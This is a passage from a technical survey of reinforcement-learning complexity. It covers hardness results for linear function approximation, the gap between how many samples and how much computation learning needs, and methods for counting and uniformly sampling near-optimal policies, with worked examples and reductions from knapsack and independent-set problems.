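Although at most d directions in d-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. The features assign each action one of these nearly perpendicular directions, and θ* points along the hidden action's direction, apart from a constant component that is the same whichever action is hidden. The hidden action therefore has a clearly higher value than the others, but trying the others gives almost no information about which action it is.

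If the directions overlap by at most 1/4, the hidden action's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each level up the tree. Over 50 levels, an advantage far too small to measure at the bottom becomes at least 0.25 at the top. At this depth, the random rewards on the last level appear less than once in 1.9 billion tries. A planner can find the hidden action only by trying it by chance or by collecting enough of these rare rewards. With 2,701 features, the construction has about 1.4 billion actions, and the proof's constants imply that a planner needs at least 100 million queries on average in the worst case. Doubling both the horizon and the number of features raises this lower bound to about 10¹⁷ queries.

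To show that no strategy helps, Weisz and colleagues compare these tasks with a decoy in which every reward is zero. If a planner makes fewer queries than a quarter of the number of actions, there is at least one action that it is unlikely to try in the decoy. When the hidden action in the real task is that one, the planner will usually get the same results as in the decoy and fail to find it.

The construction behind the bound has deterministic transitions and is random only in its last rewards, but the bound depends on that randomness. For tasks with no randomness, Wen and Van Roy had already found a method that takes a suboptimal action at most d times, however many episodes it plays. The construction also needs exponentially many actions, and Weisz and colleagues left open whether planning would be easy with only a few.

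### Few samples, too much computation

With a fixed number of actions, later methods need only polynomially many samples, but they may need exponential time to process them. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proof that, under a standard conjecture, such a gap between samples and computing time is unavoidable. Kane and colleagues assume more than Weisz and colleagues do: the optimal values of both states and actions are linear in known features, transitions are deterministic, and there are only two actions. Du and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a learner needs only polynomially many samples under these assumptions. Kane and colleagues prove that no randomised polynomial-time program can reliably find a policy within 1/4 of optimal unless NP equals RP, which almost nobody expects. RP is the class of yes-or-no questions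 that randomised programs can answer in polynomial time with no false "yes" and a limited chance of a false "no".

The proof, first given for three actions, turns a logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle has many conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, and at most one setting that meets them all. A state is a setting of the variables together with a condition that it violates, and each of the three actions flips one of the variables in that condition. The solution meets the condition, so it differs from the current setting in at least one of those variables, and flipping that variable brings the agent closer to the solution. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the solution. If it runs out of steps first, it gets a reward so rarely that a polynomial-time program will almost certainly never receive one. Kane and colleagues choose these rewards so that the optimal values are linear.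 A program that finds a good policy therefore also solves the puzzle.

The conjecture that NP differs from RP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane et al., 2023) proves a lower bound on running time that is exponential in the number of features and the horizon, under the stronger conjecture that even randomised programs need exponential time for such puzzles.

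Programs often solve hard-looking prediction problems well in practice, but *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) gives evidence that good prediction is not enough to make reinforcement learning tractable. The paper studies block MDPs, in which a small number of hidden states produce rich observations such as camera images. Each observation comes from only one hidden state, but the agent doesn't know the rule that links observations to states.

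In the simplest example from Golowich and colleagues, the hidden state is one bit, and each observation includes a clue to it that only a secret key can unlock. Suppose the unlocked clue is right 51% of the time. A learner whose observations come with correct labels can combine the clue with the label to get a hint about the key that is also right 51% of the time. An exploring agent has no labels, so it has to compare two observations from the same episode. Because both are noisy, the resulting hint is right only 50.02% of the time. Golowich and colleagues assume, as a variant of a common assumption in cryptography, that the time needed to recover the key grows faster than any fixed power as the hints get weaker. With longer episodes, in which random actions no longer explore well, they construct tasks where exploration takes longer than prediction by any chosen polynomial factor.

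They also prove, under a different cryptographic assumption, that even with a prediction tool that takes no computing time to use, finding a rewarding policy would require either exponential time from the learner or exponentially fine accuracy from the tool. In the hard tasks, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the learner has no useful labels for the tool to predict. Some methods use a stronger tool that makes predictions from two observations at different times. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) continues this work by examining which prediction tools are necessary and which are sufficient for learning in block MDPs.

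### Assumptions that make learning efficient

Efficient methods exist when the features represent more than the optimal values, for example when the action values of every policy are linear in the features. In that case, a planner with a simulator that can start from any chosen state needs only polynomial time and polynomially many queries, even if there are exponentially many actions.

This result extends to imperfect features, but the loss may be much larger than the features' error. If d features represent every policy's values to within an error of e, known methods efficiently find a policy whose loss is on the order of √d × e. Weisz and colleagues report that reducing the loss to the order of e again requires exponentially many queries. With 10,000 features, √d is 100, so an error of 0.01 may mean a loss of around 1.

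A different assumption, linear Bellman completeness, requires that the Bellman update turn every linear function of the features into another linear function. Value iteration can then update d weights instead of a table of state values. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that adding a feature can break this property, because the update must then also work for all the new functions the feature allows. Adding features never breaks the assumption that every policy's values are linear in the features.

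In the table below, "polynomial" refers to the number of features, the horizon and the inverse of the tolerance.

| What is linear in the features | Other conditions | Samples | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal action values | Exponentially many actions | Exponential | Exponential |
| Optimal action and state values | Two actions, deterministic transitions | Polynomial | Not polynomial unless NP = RP |
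| Every policy's action values | Simulator | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Every policy's action values | No simulator, deterministic transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Every policy's action values | No simulator, random transitions | Polynomial | No efficient method known to Ke and colleagues |
| Bellman update of any linear function | Deterministic transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Bellman update of any linear function | Random transitions | Polynomial | Efficient methods only under further conditions, such as a small fixed number of actions |
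| Transition probabilities and rewards | None | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Two of these positive results date from 2026. Ke and colleagues gave the first efficient method for learning without a simulator when every policy's values are linear and transitions are deterministic. Their method stops changing the policy in states where it has enough data about every action, so its old data still describe the current policy. Although the number of episodes it needs is polynomial, that number can still be very large. With d features and H steps per episode, the average loss per episode after T episodes is at most dH³/√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten features and ten steps, this bound reaches 0.1 after ten billion episodes.

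*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) does the same for linear Bellman completeness. Its algorithm first builds a small set of policies that together reach every relevant combination of features, then plans with data from these policies. When the set of actions is very large, the algorithm also needs a quick way to find the best action for given weights.

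*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) includes a lower bound on the data required by learners that have only recorded episodes. Even with one state and two actions, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of episodes needed.

Weakening the assumption can make the problem hard again. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the values are linear only for policies in a given class. In a real task, we usually don't know which of these assumptions hold, because testing them would require knowing the values of a great many policies.

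### The best policy in a restricted class

Another approach, which makes no assumption about values, is to fix a class of policies, such as all settings of a small neural network, and search for the best one. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, show that the amount of simulation needed does not depend on the number of states, even if there are infinitely many and the agent observes them only partially.

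The obvious method simulates each policy separately, so its cost is proportional to the number of policies. An episode played under one policy says little about another that soon chooses differently. Kearns and colleagues instead build trees like those of sparse sampling, but with only one sample per action. Any deterministic policy follows one path through such a tree, so the same trees can be used to score all the policies. A policy's estimated value is its average score over m trees. For a finite class Π, every estimate is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if m is on the order of

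(V_max/ε)² × (log |Π| + log(1/δ))

where V_max is the largest possible value. For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, doubling the number of policies adds about 7,000 trees, up to a constant factor. For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension takes the place of log |Π|. It measures how many situations the class can handle in every possible combination of ways. For simple linear rules, it equals the number of weights.

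Building the trees takes the most computation. In this example each tree must be 51 steps deep, and with two actions it has about 2 × 10¹⁵ nodes. A program can avoid building whole trees by improving one policy gradually, because it then needs only the path that the current policy takes through each tree. Such a search may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists elsewhere in the class. Searching the whole class can be infeasible, as it is for small plans.

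Even a complete search guarantees only a policy close to the best in the class. On the ten-cell floor, for example, the four policies that each take one fixed action in every state all have a value of 0. Each is therefore the best in the class of those four, although the optimal value is 0.6561.

### Why strong performance is not a certificate

A program can estimate a policy's value by running the policy, but the runs do not measure how close that value is to optimal. An upper bound on the optimal value would limit how large the gap can be. If a policy earns 9.5 and no policy can earn more than 10, it is within 0.5 of optimal. When rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, 10 is always a valid bound, but it is often far too high to be useful. The inequalities used in linear programming can give tighter bounds, since any numbers V(s) that satisfy them are at least as high as the optimal values.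 However, verifying that the numbers satisfy the inequalities requires checking every state and action.

For some tasks, we can bound how far a policy is from optimal. Ng and colleagues trained a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 10 metres in radius and a kilometre away. Its median route was under 1.1 kilometres, compared with about 7 for an earlier method. No route can be shorter than 990 metres, so the median route was at most about 11% longer than the shortest possible. The comparison with the earlier method alone would show only that the new policy was better.

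If a planner in the hidden-action tasks has received only zero rewards, its experience does not determine whether it is in the decoy, where every policy is optimal, or in a task where its first choice loses at least 0.25. Researchers who need to score the planner's policy often replace the unknown optimum with a reference value.

In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a proof that checkers ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. A program that follows the proof cannot lose from the starting position, so no program can do better against a perfect opponent. Schaeffer's program Chinook had matched the best human players in the 1990s, but those results could not show that its play was optimal.

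*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be superhuman, yet they lost to human amateurs. Nobody has solved full-size Go, but when the rules exclude draws, one colour has a winning strategy, so a perfect player that takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against anyone. If the colours were evenly split, KataGo's win rate of under 3% was more than 47 percentage points below what perfect play guarantees.

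A policy that loses in this way is far from optimal against the worst opponent. Surviving an attack doesn't prove that a policy is near-optimal, because another opponent may still find a weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of these opponents' reliable attacks were variations on the same trap, involving a ring-shaped group of stones.

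## Counting near-optimal policies

When an MDP's description lists every state, a program can compute the exact optimal values and the value of any given policy in polynomial time, so it can check whether that policy is near-optimal. But unless some widely believed conjectures are false, no efficient method can count the near-optimal policies exactly, or even to within a factor of two, for every MDP.

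### Policies that are optimal in every state

One kind of count is easy. Let Q*(s, a) be the most an agent can earn if it starts in state s, takes action a and behaves optimally afterwards. A policy is optimal wherever the agent starts if, in every state, it takes an action for which Q*(s, a) equals the optimal value V*(s). The choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another, so Abel and colleagues multiply the number of optimal actions state by state:

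∏_s |{a : Q*(s, a) = V*(s)}|

On the ten-cell floor, "up" and "right" are both optimal in four cells of the bottom row. Five other cells have a single optimal action. In the prize cell, all four actions are equally good because the game is over. There are therefore 2⁴ × 1⁵ × 4 = 64 optimal policies.

The formula does not give the number of policies that are optimal from the start cell, which is 5,120, because a policy's actions in some cells determine whether its actions in others matter.

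### A budget shared between states

A tolerance creates another kind of dependence between states. Suppose an episode starts in one of four states, each equally likely. The agent can collect a reward, worth 3, 5, 6 or 7 depending on the state, or collect nothing, and the episode then ends. A policy specifies which to do in each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards it would collect in the four states, divided by four. The best policy collects every reward and has a value of 21/4 = 5.25.

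With a tolerance of 2, a policy needs a value of at least 3.25, so it can forgo rewards totaling at most 8. Six of the 16 choices qualify: forgoing nothing, forgoing any one of the four rewards, and forgoing both the 3 and the 5. Only one of these is optimal, and the product formula gives the same count because each state has one optimal action.

The six near-optimal policies can't be counted with such a product, because whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on what the policy does in the others. The total loss across the four states can be at most 8. A policy can therefore forgo the 6 or the 7, but not both, since it would then lose 13.

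### The reduction from subset sum

In the formula that Abel and colleagues give, the bad-policy density of an MDP M is

BPD_τ(M) = (number of deterministic policies π with V^π(s₀) ≤ τ) / (number of deterministic policies)

where s₀ is the start state and τ is the threshold. For a near-optimal set, τ is the optimal value minus the tolerance. By this definition, a policy whose value is exactly τ is bad, but the paper's appendix treats it as good. The difference matters in the four-reward example, because the policy that forgoes the 3 and the 5 has a value of exactly 3.25. The definition gives five good choices, while the appendix's convention gives the six counted above.

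Abel and colleagues use the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, to show that computing the density is hard. The problem is to decide whether some selection from a list of N non-negative whole numbers adds up to exactly a target t.

The list becomes an MDP much like the four-reward example, with one state for each number, plus a start state and an end state. From the start, either of two actions leads to one of the N number states uniformly at random. In the state for the number u, one action earns u and the other earns nothing, and both end the episode. There is no discounting. Every policy therefore selects a subset of the numbers, and its value is their sum divided by N. The bad-policy density at τ is the fraction of subsets whose sum is at most N × τ.

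A program that could compute this density could solve the subset-sum problem by computing the density at two thresholds, one slightly above t/N and one slightly below. The difference between the two results is the fraction of selections that add up to exactly t. For the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 and a target of 13, the density is 11/16 at a threshold of 13.5/4 and 10/16 at 12.5/4. The difference is 1/16 because one selection, 6 and 7, adds up to 13. For a target of 17, both densities are 14/16, so no selection adds up to 17.

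This makes computing the density NP-hard. Abel and colleagues state #P-hardness as an immediate corollary, but it does not follow from NP-hardness alone, because a reduction can preserve the yes-or-no answer while changing the number of solutions. In this reduction, though, each selection corresponds to exactly four policies, since the two actions in the start state and the two in the end state make no difference. Multiplying the difference in density by 2^N therefore gives the number of selections that add up to t. Counting those selections is #P-complete, and *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2025) uses this fact in a different hardness proof for MDPs.

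Counting near-optimal policies in the MDPs from this proof is hard only if the rewards have many digits. When the rewards are small whole numbers, a program can go through them one at a time and record how many selections reach each possible total. For a hundred rewards of at most 1,000, there are at most 100,001 totals, and the count takes about ten million additions. If each reward had a hundred digits instead, there would be too many totals to record.

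### Estimating the density from random policies

A simple way to estimate the good-policy density is to draw policies uniformly from the whole policy space, compute the value of each and report the fraction that are good. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, the estimate is within ε of the true density, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of draws is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.01, this is about 26,500 policies, regardless of the number of states. In their appendix, Abel and colleagues divide by ε instead of ε², but they treat ε as a constant, so the mistake does not affect their conclusion that the method takes polynomial time.

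This is an additive approximation, which limits the absolute size of the error. It works well on the ten-cell floor with a threshold of 0.5, where the good-policy density is 0.55% and 26,500 draws would include about 146 good policies. On the floor with fifty columns, optimal policies are so rare that a sample of any feasible size will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be zero. That is well within 0.01 of the truth, but the estimate would still be zero if good policies were a trillion times more common. Finding a single good policy takes 1/density draws on average, and estimating the density to within 10% of its true value takes a few hundred times as many.

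A learner that tries policies at random has the same problem. Abel and colleagues describe an algorithm that repeatedly draws a policy, runs it for enough episodes to estimate its value, and discards it if the estimate is at or below the threshold. The number of policies it has to try depends on the density and not directly on the number of states or actions. The chance that k draws are all bad is BPD^k, so at a good-policy density of 0.55%, 836 draws include a good policy 99% of the time. The paper's formula mistakenly uses the good-policy density as the base, so it gives a smaller number of draws when good policies are rarer. Abel and colleagues present the algorithm only to illustrate how learning time can depend on the density, and call it impractical in many settings.

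### Densities in a chain and a small grid

Abel and colleagues calculated the bad-policy density exactly for some small N-chains, which are rows of N states where the agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. Moving right in the last state gives a reward of 1. In the harder variant, moving right anywhere else gives −0.2 and moving left gives 0.05. In the easier variant, those rewards are 0 and 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, they computed the value of every policy and compared the densities at thresholds spaced evenly between the lowest and highest values. As the threshold rose, the density increased sharply in the harder variant and more gradually in the easier one.

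A chain of five states shows why. We assume that an agent that tries to move off either end stays where it is. There are 32 policies, and in both variants the best one always moves right. In the harder variant, the best policy is worth about 15.5 and the next-best value is 1, from staying at the left end, so only one policy in 32 is good over 83% of the range of values. In the easier variant, the best policy is worth 16.3 and staying at the left end is worth 10. Half of all policies stay there, because this only requires choosing "left" in the first state. The share of the range over which only one policy in 32 is good therefore falls to 52%.

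Abel and colleagues also found that adding states to the chain increased the density of bad policies most when the chain was short. At a high threshold, only the policy that always moves right is good, and each added state halves its share of all policies. The density of bad policies therefore rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, with each increase half the size of the last.

Their other experiment used a textbook grid of four columns and three rows, with a wall in one cell. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering a lava cell, and either event ends the episode. Abel and colleagues varied the probability that the agent slips and takes a random action instead of the one it chose. The grid has 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 deterministic policies, so they estimated the density from 500 random policies for each setting and threshold.

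If the agent never slips, tracing its routes gives exact counts. Two routes reach the goal without touching the lava. Each fixes the action in five cells, so 2 × 4⁶ = 8,192 policies (0.2%) succeed. Another 33,856 (0.8%) lead into the lava, and the remaining 99% reach neither cell and earn nothing. The bad-policy density is therefore below 1% for any threshold below zero and at least 99.8% for any threshold above zero. The estimates of Abel and colleagues show the same jump.

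A sample of 500 policies is too small to measure how common the rare policies are here. If 0.2% of policies reach the goal, 500 draws contain no successful policy about 38% of the time. The estimated curves also dip in places, although the true bad-policy density cannot fall as the threshold rises. Using the same 500 policies at every threshold would have prevented the dips, but the sample could still have contained no successful policies.

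When Abel and colleagues replaced the lava with an empty cell, slipping made more policies good, because an agent that moves at random eventually reaches the goal. They also noticed that the grid looked harder overall without lava. But if the agent never slips, removing the lava doubles the share of successful policies, from 0.2% to 0.4%. The grid looks harder because the thresholds run from the lowest value to the highest. Nearly every policy is good at thresholds below zero, which make up about half of the thresholds with lava and none without it. Comparing densities across tasks therefore requires deciding how to align their ranges of value.

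### Counting in stages

Abel and colleagues expect most tasks of practical interest to have very few good policies. For such tasks, a useful estimate of the density of good policies has to be a multiplicative approximation, meaning that it falls within, for example, 10% of the true figure. They propose obtaining one by breaking the density into a product of larger fractions, an approach Jerrum and Sinclair used in 1989 to estimate the number of matchings in a graph.

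The method puts the states in an arbitrary order and works through a series of modified problems. In stage i, a policy controls only the first i states, and the agent acts optimally in the rest. In stage 0, the policy controls no states, so every policy qualifies if the optimal value reaches the threshold. In the last stage, the policy controls every state, so the qualifying policies are the good policies of the original MDP.

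In the four-reward example with a tolerance of 2, the stages look like this:

| Rewards the policy controls | Choices that qualify | Share of the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | – |
| 3 | 16 | 100% |
| 3 and 5 | 16 | 100% |
| 3, 5 and 6 | 10 | 62.5% |
| 3, 5, 6 and 7 | 6 | 60% |

Multiplying 16 by all the shares gives 6. Giving a policy control of another state can never raise its value, so each set lies inside the one before it. With two actions, each set contains at least half of the previous one, because a policy that drops out when it gains control of a state must take the wrong action there, and the policy that differs from it only in that state remains. With A actions, each set contains at least 1/A of the previous one.

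The method estimates each share by drawing policies uniformly from the larger set and testing how many belong to the smaller one. The paper's text swaps the two sets, which is a mistake because every policy drawn from the smaller set would pass the test. The test takes polynomial time, because a program only has to fix the actions in the controlled states and find the best actions for the rest.

No share is tiny, so a moderate number of samples is enough. The floor with fifty columns has a hundred states and four actions, so every share is at least a quarter. With 30,000 samples per stage, or three million in total, the final estimate has a standard error of at most about 10%.

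However, the method assumes that it is possible to draw uniformly from the set at each stage. In later stages, the qualifying policies can be almost as rare as the good policies, so drawing them is also hard. Abel and colleagues suspected that a polynomial-time sampler exists, because researchers have found them for similar problems, but they did not prove it.

### Where the staged method can work

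For the MDPs in the subset-sum proof, counting near-optimal policies is the same as counting solutions to a knapsack problem. The rewards are the weights of the items, and the amount of reward a policy can forgo while staying near-optimal is the capacity of the knapsack. In the four-reward example, the weights are 3, 5, 6 and 7 and the capacity is 8. Computing the exact count is #P-hard, but several methods approximate it efficiently.

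*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes a method by Dyer that also draws from a larger set and tests for membership of a smaller one. For n items and a capacity of b, the method rounds every weight down to a whole multiple of b/n². With a hundred items, the capacity is then 10,000 units, and a table of totals is small enough to count the rounded problem's solutions exactly and draw from them uniformly. Rounding lets in some selections that are too heavy, but by at most b/n. An overweight selection must contain an item heavier than b/n, so removing its heaviest item brings it within the capacity. The rounded problem therefore has at most n + 1 times as many solutions as the original, so on average at least one draw in 101 solves the original problem, which is often enough to estimate the proportion that do.

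Other methods are deterministic. They compress the table of totals, keeping an entry only where the number of selections up to that total has grown by some factor, such as 1.1. A hundred items have 2¹⁰⁰ selections, so about 730 entries are enough, however many digits the weights have. Jin, Park and Saha (2026), in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, reduced the running time for a relative error of ε from about n^2.5/ε^1.5, the previous best for a deterministic method, to about n^2.4/ε^1.4, ignoring logarithms. They sort the items by weight and assign alternate items to two groups. They prove that nearly all selections within the capacity are then split almost evenly between the groups, so the program can skip most combinations of totals when it merges the two tables.

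### Why no sampler works for every MDP

If a sampler of the kind Abel and colleagues hoped for worked efficiently on all MDPs, NP would equal RP.

Suppose jobs arrive at random, and for each job the policy chooses one of two workshops, either of which can do it. To finish a job, the agent must take L correct actions in a row in that workshop, with two actions available at each step. A finished job earns 1, and any wrong action ends the episode with nothing. The states inside a workshop do not record which job the agent brought, so the policy acts the same way there for every job. The policy is optimal from the start if it acts correctly in every workshop it uses. In a workshop it never uses, it can act in any of 2^L ways.

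In an example with three workshops, A, B and C, and L = 10, A or B can do the first job, and B or C can do the second. If B does both jobs, the actions in A and C can be anything, which gives 1,024² = 1,048,576 optimal policies. Each of the other three ways to assign the jobs leaves one workshop unused and adds 1,024 policies, for a total of 1,051,648. The product formula gives only 4, because it requires correct actions even in unused workshops. Since the total is slightly more than 1,024², we can infer from it that at most two workshops can be unused at once.

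The same inference works on a larger scale. With m jobs there are 2^m ways to assign them, so if L is m + 3, estimating the number of optimal policies to within a factor of two is enough to tell how many workshops can stand idle. If we draw the workshops as points and connect any two that share a job, the idle workshops must form an independent set, meaning that no two of them are directly connected. Finding the size of the largest independent set is NP-hard, so an efficient approximation of the policy count would solve an NP-hard problem. An efficient sampler would too, because the staged method would turn it into such an approximation. Every reward in this task is 0 or 1, so the difficulty does not come from long numbers.

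Similar limits apply to counting independent sets. According to *Improved Inapproximability Results for Counting Independent Sets in the Hard-Core Model* (2011), counting them exactly is #P-complete even if no point has more than three connections. If each set has a weight that grows steeply enough with its size, even approximating the total weight is infeasible unless NP equals RP. In the workshop task, each idle workshop multiplies the number of policies by 2^L, which has the same effect as a steep weight.

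The difficulty remains if we allow a small fixed tolerance. *Path Coupling Using Stopping Times and Counting Independent Sets and Colourings* relies on the fact that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can approximate the size of the largest independent set beyond a certain accuracy, even if no point has more than four connections. Suppose that each of n workshops can do at most four jobs, and that a policy may fail on 0.1% of jobs. There are at most 2n jobs, so these failures let the policy leave at most 0.002n more workshops idle. At least n/5 workshops can stand idle anyway, so the failures change the maximum number of idle workshops by at most 1%. With somewhat longer sequences of actions, we could still use a rough count of the near-optimal policies to find the maximum to within 1%, and a smaller fixed tolerance would let us find it more precisely.

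This extension to a fixed tolerance requires a discount factor of 1 or very close to it. If the discount factor is 0.9, a reward at the end of a hundred-step sequence is worth less than 0.00003, so a policy that fails at every job is still within 0.1 of optimal.

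## Drawing near-optimal policies uniformly

Unless NP equals RP, no efficient method can sample near-optimal policies uniformly, even approximately, in every MDP. Several methods still work on some kinds of task, and one may fail on a task that is easy for another.

### Drawing until a good policy turns up

Rejection sampling draws policies uniformly from the whole policy space, computes the value of each and keeps the first one that reaches the threshold. Every near-optimal policy is equally likely to be drawn each time, so the result is exactly uniform over the near-optimal set.

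The average number of draws is one divided by the good-policy density. Suppose a chain has 30 states with two actions each, and a policy is good only if it takes the right action in every state. The density is then 1/2³⁰, and the sampler needs about 1.07 billion draws on average. At a million policies per second, this takes 18 minutes. A chain of 60 states would take about 36,500 years.

An unlucky sampler needs far more draws than the average. A 99% chance of success on the 30-state chain takes about 4.9 billion draws.

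A program can save some work by choosing actions only as the agent reaches new states and stopping at the first mistake. On the chain, this cuts the number of choices per attempt from 30 to about two, but the program still needs a billion attempts.

### Building a policy state by state

A program can avoid failed attempts by going through the states in a set order, choosing an action for each, and allowing only actions that still let it complete a good policy. It tests each action as in the staged method, by filling in the best actions for the remaining states. It finishes a good policy after at most S × A tests.

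A program can use the same tests to list every near-optimal policy. After listing each policy, it backs up to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. The time between policies is polynomial in the number of states, but the full list still takes a long time if there are many policies.

Choosing at random among the allowed actions does not give a uniform sample. In the four-reward example, a policy is good if the rewards it forgoes total at most 8. Suppose the program takes the states in the order 7, 6, 5, 3 and tosses a coin whenever both actions are allowed. If it forgoes the 7, it has to collect everything else, so half of all runs end in that one policy. If it collects the 7 and forgoes the 6, it again has no choices left, so a quarter of runs end in that policy. The other four good policies share the remaining quarter. Reversing the order of the states gives a different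 bias.

| Rewards forgone | Order 7, 6, 5, 3 | Order 3, 5, 6, 7 | Uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 and 5 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| None | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/6 |

The bias can be enormous in larger tasks. Suppose a task has one reward of 100 and 99 rewards of 1, and a near-optimal policy can forgo up to 100 in total. A policy that forgoes the large reward must collect all the small ones. A policy that collects the large reward can collect or forgo each of the others, so there are 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, such policies. If the program starts with the large reward, half of its draws will be the one policy that forgoes that reward, and someone who looked at a hundred draws would think that policy was typical.

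So listing a set can be easy even when sampling from it uniformly is hard. *On The Complexity of Enumeration* (2017), in a review of results by Leslie Goldberg, explains that listing is never hard when uniform sampling is easy. With an efficient uniform sampler, you can list a set by drawing from it repeatedly and writing down each new member. Listing all six policies in the table this way takes 14.7 draws on average.

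### Counting completions

To remove the bias, the program can choose each action with a probability proportional to the number of good policies that remain possible after it. Only one of the six good policies skips the 7, so the program skips it with probability 1/6. Of the five policies that collect the 7, one skips the 6, so after collecting the 7 the program skips the 6 with probability 1/5. The program therefore draws the policy that skips only the 6 with probability 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/6. The same calculation gives 1/6 for each of the other policies, whatever the order of the states.

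*Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) established this link between counting and sampling for a large family of problems, called self-reducible. *Generating graphs randomly* (2022) describes these as problems whose solutions a program can generate recursively from a few smaller instances of the same problem. Near-optimal policies fit this description because fixing the action in one state leaves an MDP with one fewer choice.

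*Relationship between Counting and Sampling* (Vigoda, 2006) shows, for a problem about graphs, that approximate counts are good enough if the program corrects for their errors. Suppose a task has 100 states with two actions each, and the program's counts are always within 0.1% of the truth. The probability of each choice is then wrong by a factor of at most 1.002. Over 100 states, some policies may come up 1.22 times as often as they should and others only 0.82 times as often. But the program can calculate the probability p with which it built a given policy, because it made every choice itself. It keeps the policy with a probability proportional to 1/p and otherwise starts again. This cancels the errors exactly, and the program keeps about four policies in five.

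A counting method that uses random numbers may occasionally fail. The sampler is then only "almost uniform", meaning that its probability of drawing from any group of policies differs from the correct probability by at most a small amount δ. On the ten-cell floor with a tolerance of 0.15, 24.4% of the near-optimal policies start with "up", so a sampler with δ = 0.01 would return such a policy between 23.4% and 25.4% of the time.

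Conversely, the staged method that Abel and colleagues proposed turns a sampler into an approximate counter. The samples need not be perfectly uniform. In Vigoda's version of the argument, a count with m stages and a relative error of ε needs samples within δ = ε/(12m) of uniform. For 100 stages and an error of 10%, δ is about 0.00008.

We can build an exact sampler from an exact counter, and we can build approximate counters and almost uniform samplers from each other. These arguments don't provide a way to build an exact counter from an exact sampler, and for some sets of policies sampling is easy even though exact counting is #P-hard.

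### Exact samples without exact counts

In the MDPs from the subset-sum proof, for example, the near-optimal policies correspond to the solutions of a knapsack problem. Dyer's method of rounding the weights can be used both to count these solutions approximately and to sample them.

The sampler uses the table of totals for the rounded weights to draw a solution of the rounded problem item by item. As *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* explains, if C(i, c) is the number of selections from the first i items that weigh at most c, the sampler includes the last item, of weight w, with probability

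C(n − 1, c − w) / C(n, c)

It then does the same for the previous item, with the remaining capacity. Finally, it checks the selection against the original weights and starts again if the selection is too heavy.

Rounding the four rewards down to multiples of 4 turns 3, 5, 6 and 7 into 0, 4, 4 and 4. With a capacity of 8, the rounded problem has 14 solutions, including all six good policies. The sampler draws uniformly from the 14 and rejects the eight bad ones, so the accepted draws are exactly uniform over the six good ones. Plain rejection sampling, which draws from all 16 policies, is nearly as efficient here. But with a hundred rewards and Dyer's finer rounding, plain rejection may need astronomically many draws, while Dyer's sampler needs at most 101 on average.

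Counting exactly requires classifying every selection correctly, including a possibly huge number just above or below the limit. The sampler only has to classify the few selections it draws. The share it rejects also gives an estimate of the count, but with a random error that shrinks only as the sample grows.

This method also works for some MDPs other than the subset-sum ones. If actions earn rewards but don't affect which states the agent visits, a policy's total loss is the sum of its losses in each state. With two actions per state, finding the policies within the tolerance is then exactly a knapsack problem. If actions do affect which states the agent visits, the loss from an action in one state depends on the policy in other states, so a table of totals no longer works.

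Sampling isn't always the fastest way to count. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* (2024) points out that sampling-based counting often takes time at least quadratic in the size of the problem, because it needs many samples to keep the random error small. Feng and Jin's algorithm avoids most of that sampling. For n items and a relative error of ε, its running time grows as n^1.5/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with n^2.5 + n²/ε² for Dyer's algorithm.

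Even in the worst case, almost uniform sampling is probably easier than exact counting. According to *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014), Jerrum and colleagues showed that approximate counting and almost uniform sampling for logical formulas both lie in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Computer scientists don't expect exact counting to lie in that class, whose problems would all become tractable if those in NP did. Both results also hold for near-optimal policies in an MDP with an explicit description, because a program can quickly check whether a policy is near-optimal.

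### Random walks over policies

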